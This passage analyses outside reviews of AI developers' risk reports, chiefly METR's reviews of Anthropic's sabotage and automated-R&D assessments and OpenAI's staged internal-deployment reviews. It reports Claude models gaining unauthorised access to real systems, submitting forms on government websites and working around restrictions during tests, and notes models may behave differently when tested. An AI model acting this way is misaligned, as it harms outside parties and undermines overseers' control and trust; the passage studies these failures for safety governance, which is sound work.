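METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with much more access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and that this also applied to future models within a stated scope.

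METR (2026) then reviewed an unredacted report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it found several supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for unwanted behaviour. The results might be less reliable if the model could tell it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

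METR had greater access but still faced the central difficulty that DeepMind's reviewers had found, that a model may behave differently in tests than in use. The access let METR reach a view on the overall risk, whereas Barrett and colleagues could conclude only that DeepMind had not proved its claim. The drawback is that readers have to trust METR's account of documents they cannot see.

These 2026 assessments also had clearer limits than DeepMind's case:

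| Assessment | Stated limit |
|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research | Opus 4.6 and less capable models only; excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview |
| METR's assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March 2026 |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Covers events up to 15 July 2026 |

The exclusion in the top row, from a footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), prevents readers from using a favourable conclusion about one model as evidence about a stronger one. The four-week window in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is equally easy to apply, but it also means the findings describe agents the companies may since have replaced.

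Anthropic does not have to obtain an outside review of every report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request one for the August report but had not. Mowshowitz also thought that a month's delay between the coverage date and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but had become "quite a while".

### Wrong descriptions of the environment

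Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that year in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

A hazard analyst who accepted that description would have had no reason to consider harm to outsiders. The models also ran without the safeguards against misuse for hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products. Leaving these safeguards out is standard practice for such tests, but it makes isolation from the internet even more important. A written statement that a test has no internet access is an assumption, and the testers need to check it before every run, for example by automatically trying to reach an outside address.

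The incidents were also difficult to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It discovered another set of transcripts, from runs with internet access, only while preparing transcripts for METR, and this set contained the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody had noticed that incident by March, when METR wrote that it was more confident because of the model's record in public use. METR's statement was accurate because the incident occurred in a test, but a clean record means little until somebody has searched for problems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

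Anthropic reported a broader group of problems in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server or worked around restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than the earlier incidents. It notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

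These cases are relevant to DeepMind's phrase "internal deployment". The person giving Claude a task worked inside a company or was running a test, but Claude's actions affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part. A developer therefore needs to declare which outside systems its model can reach, as well as which employees can use it.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) likewise reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. This supports internal trials as a way to find hazards, but it also shows that staff use carries its own risks. In the same month, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*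 (2026) advised OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards.

In September the company went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

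OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether the isolation works. After a halt order, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds.

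Under this arrangement, a change of environment is a reason to review the evidence again, even if the model has not changed. A conclusion about an isolated research model does not automatically apply once a thousand employees have connected it to their email. The reviews will work only if someone defines what each stage includes. Otherwise, "internal deployment" could again mean 200 people or the whole company. Giving the model a new tool might matter more than giving another hundred people access to it.

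OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still defines its scope loosely on this point. It applies its assessment of the gravest risks to models deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. An auditor would need to know which internal deployments are included.

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had only the published documents, so they had to guess details such as how many employees use a model and which tools it has. Outside assessors with more access may be able to find out. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees and a procedure for disputes. Assessors with that access could ask about a model's users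 and tools, then compare the answers with the company's own records.
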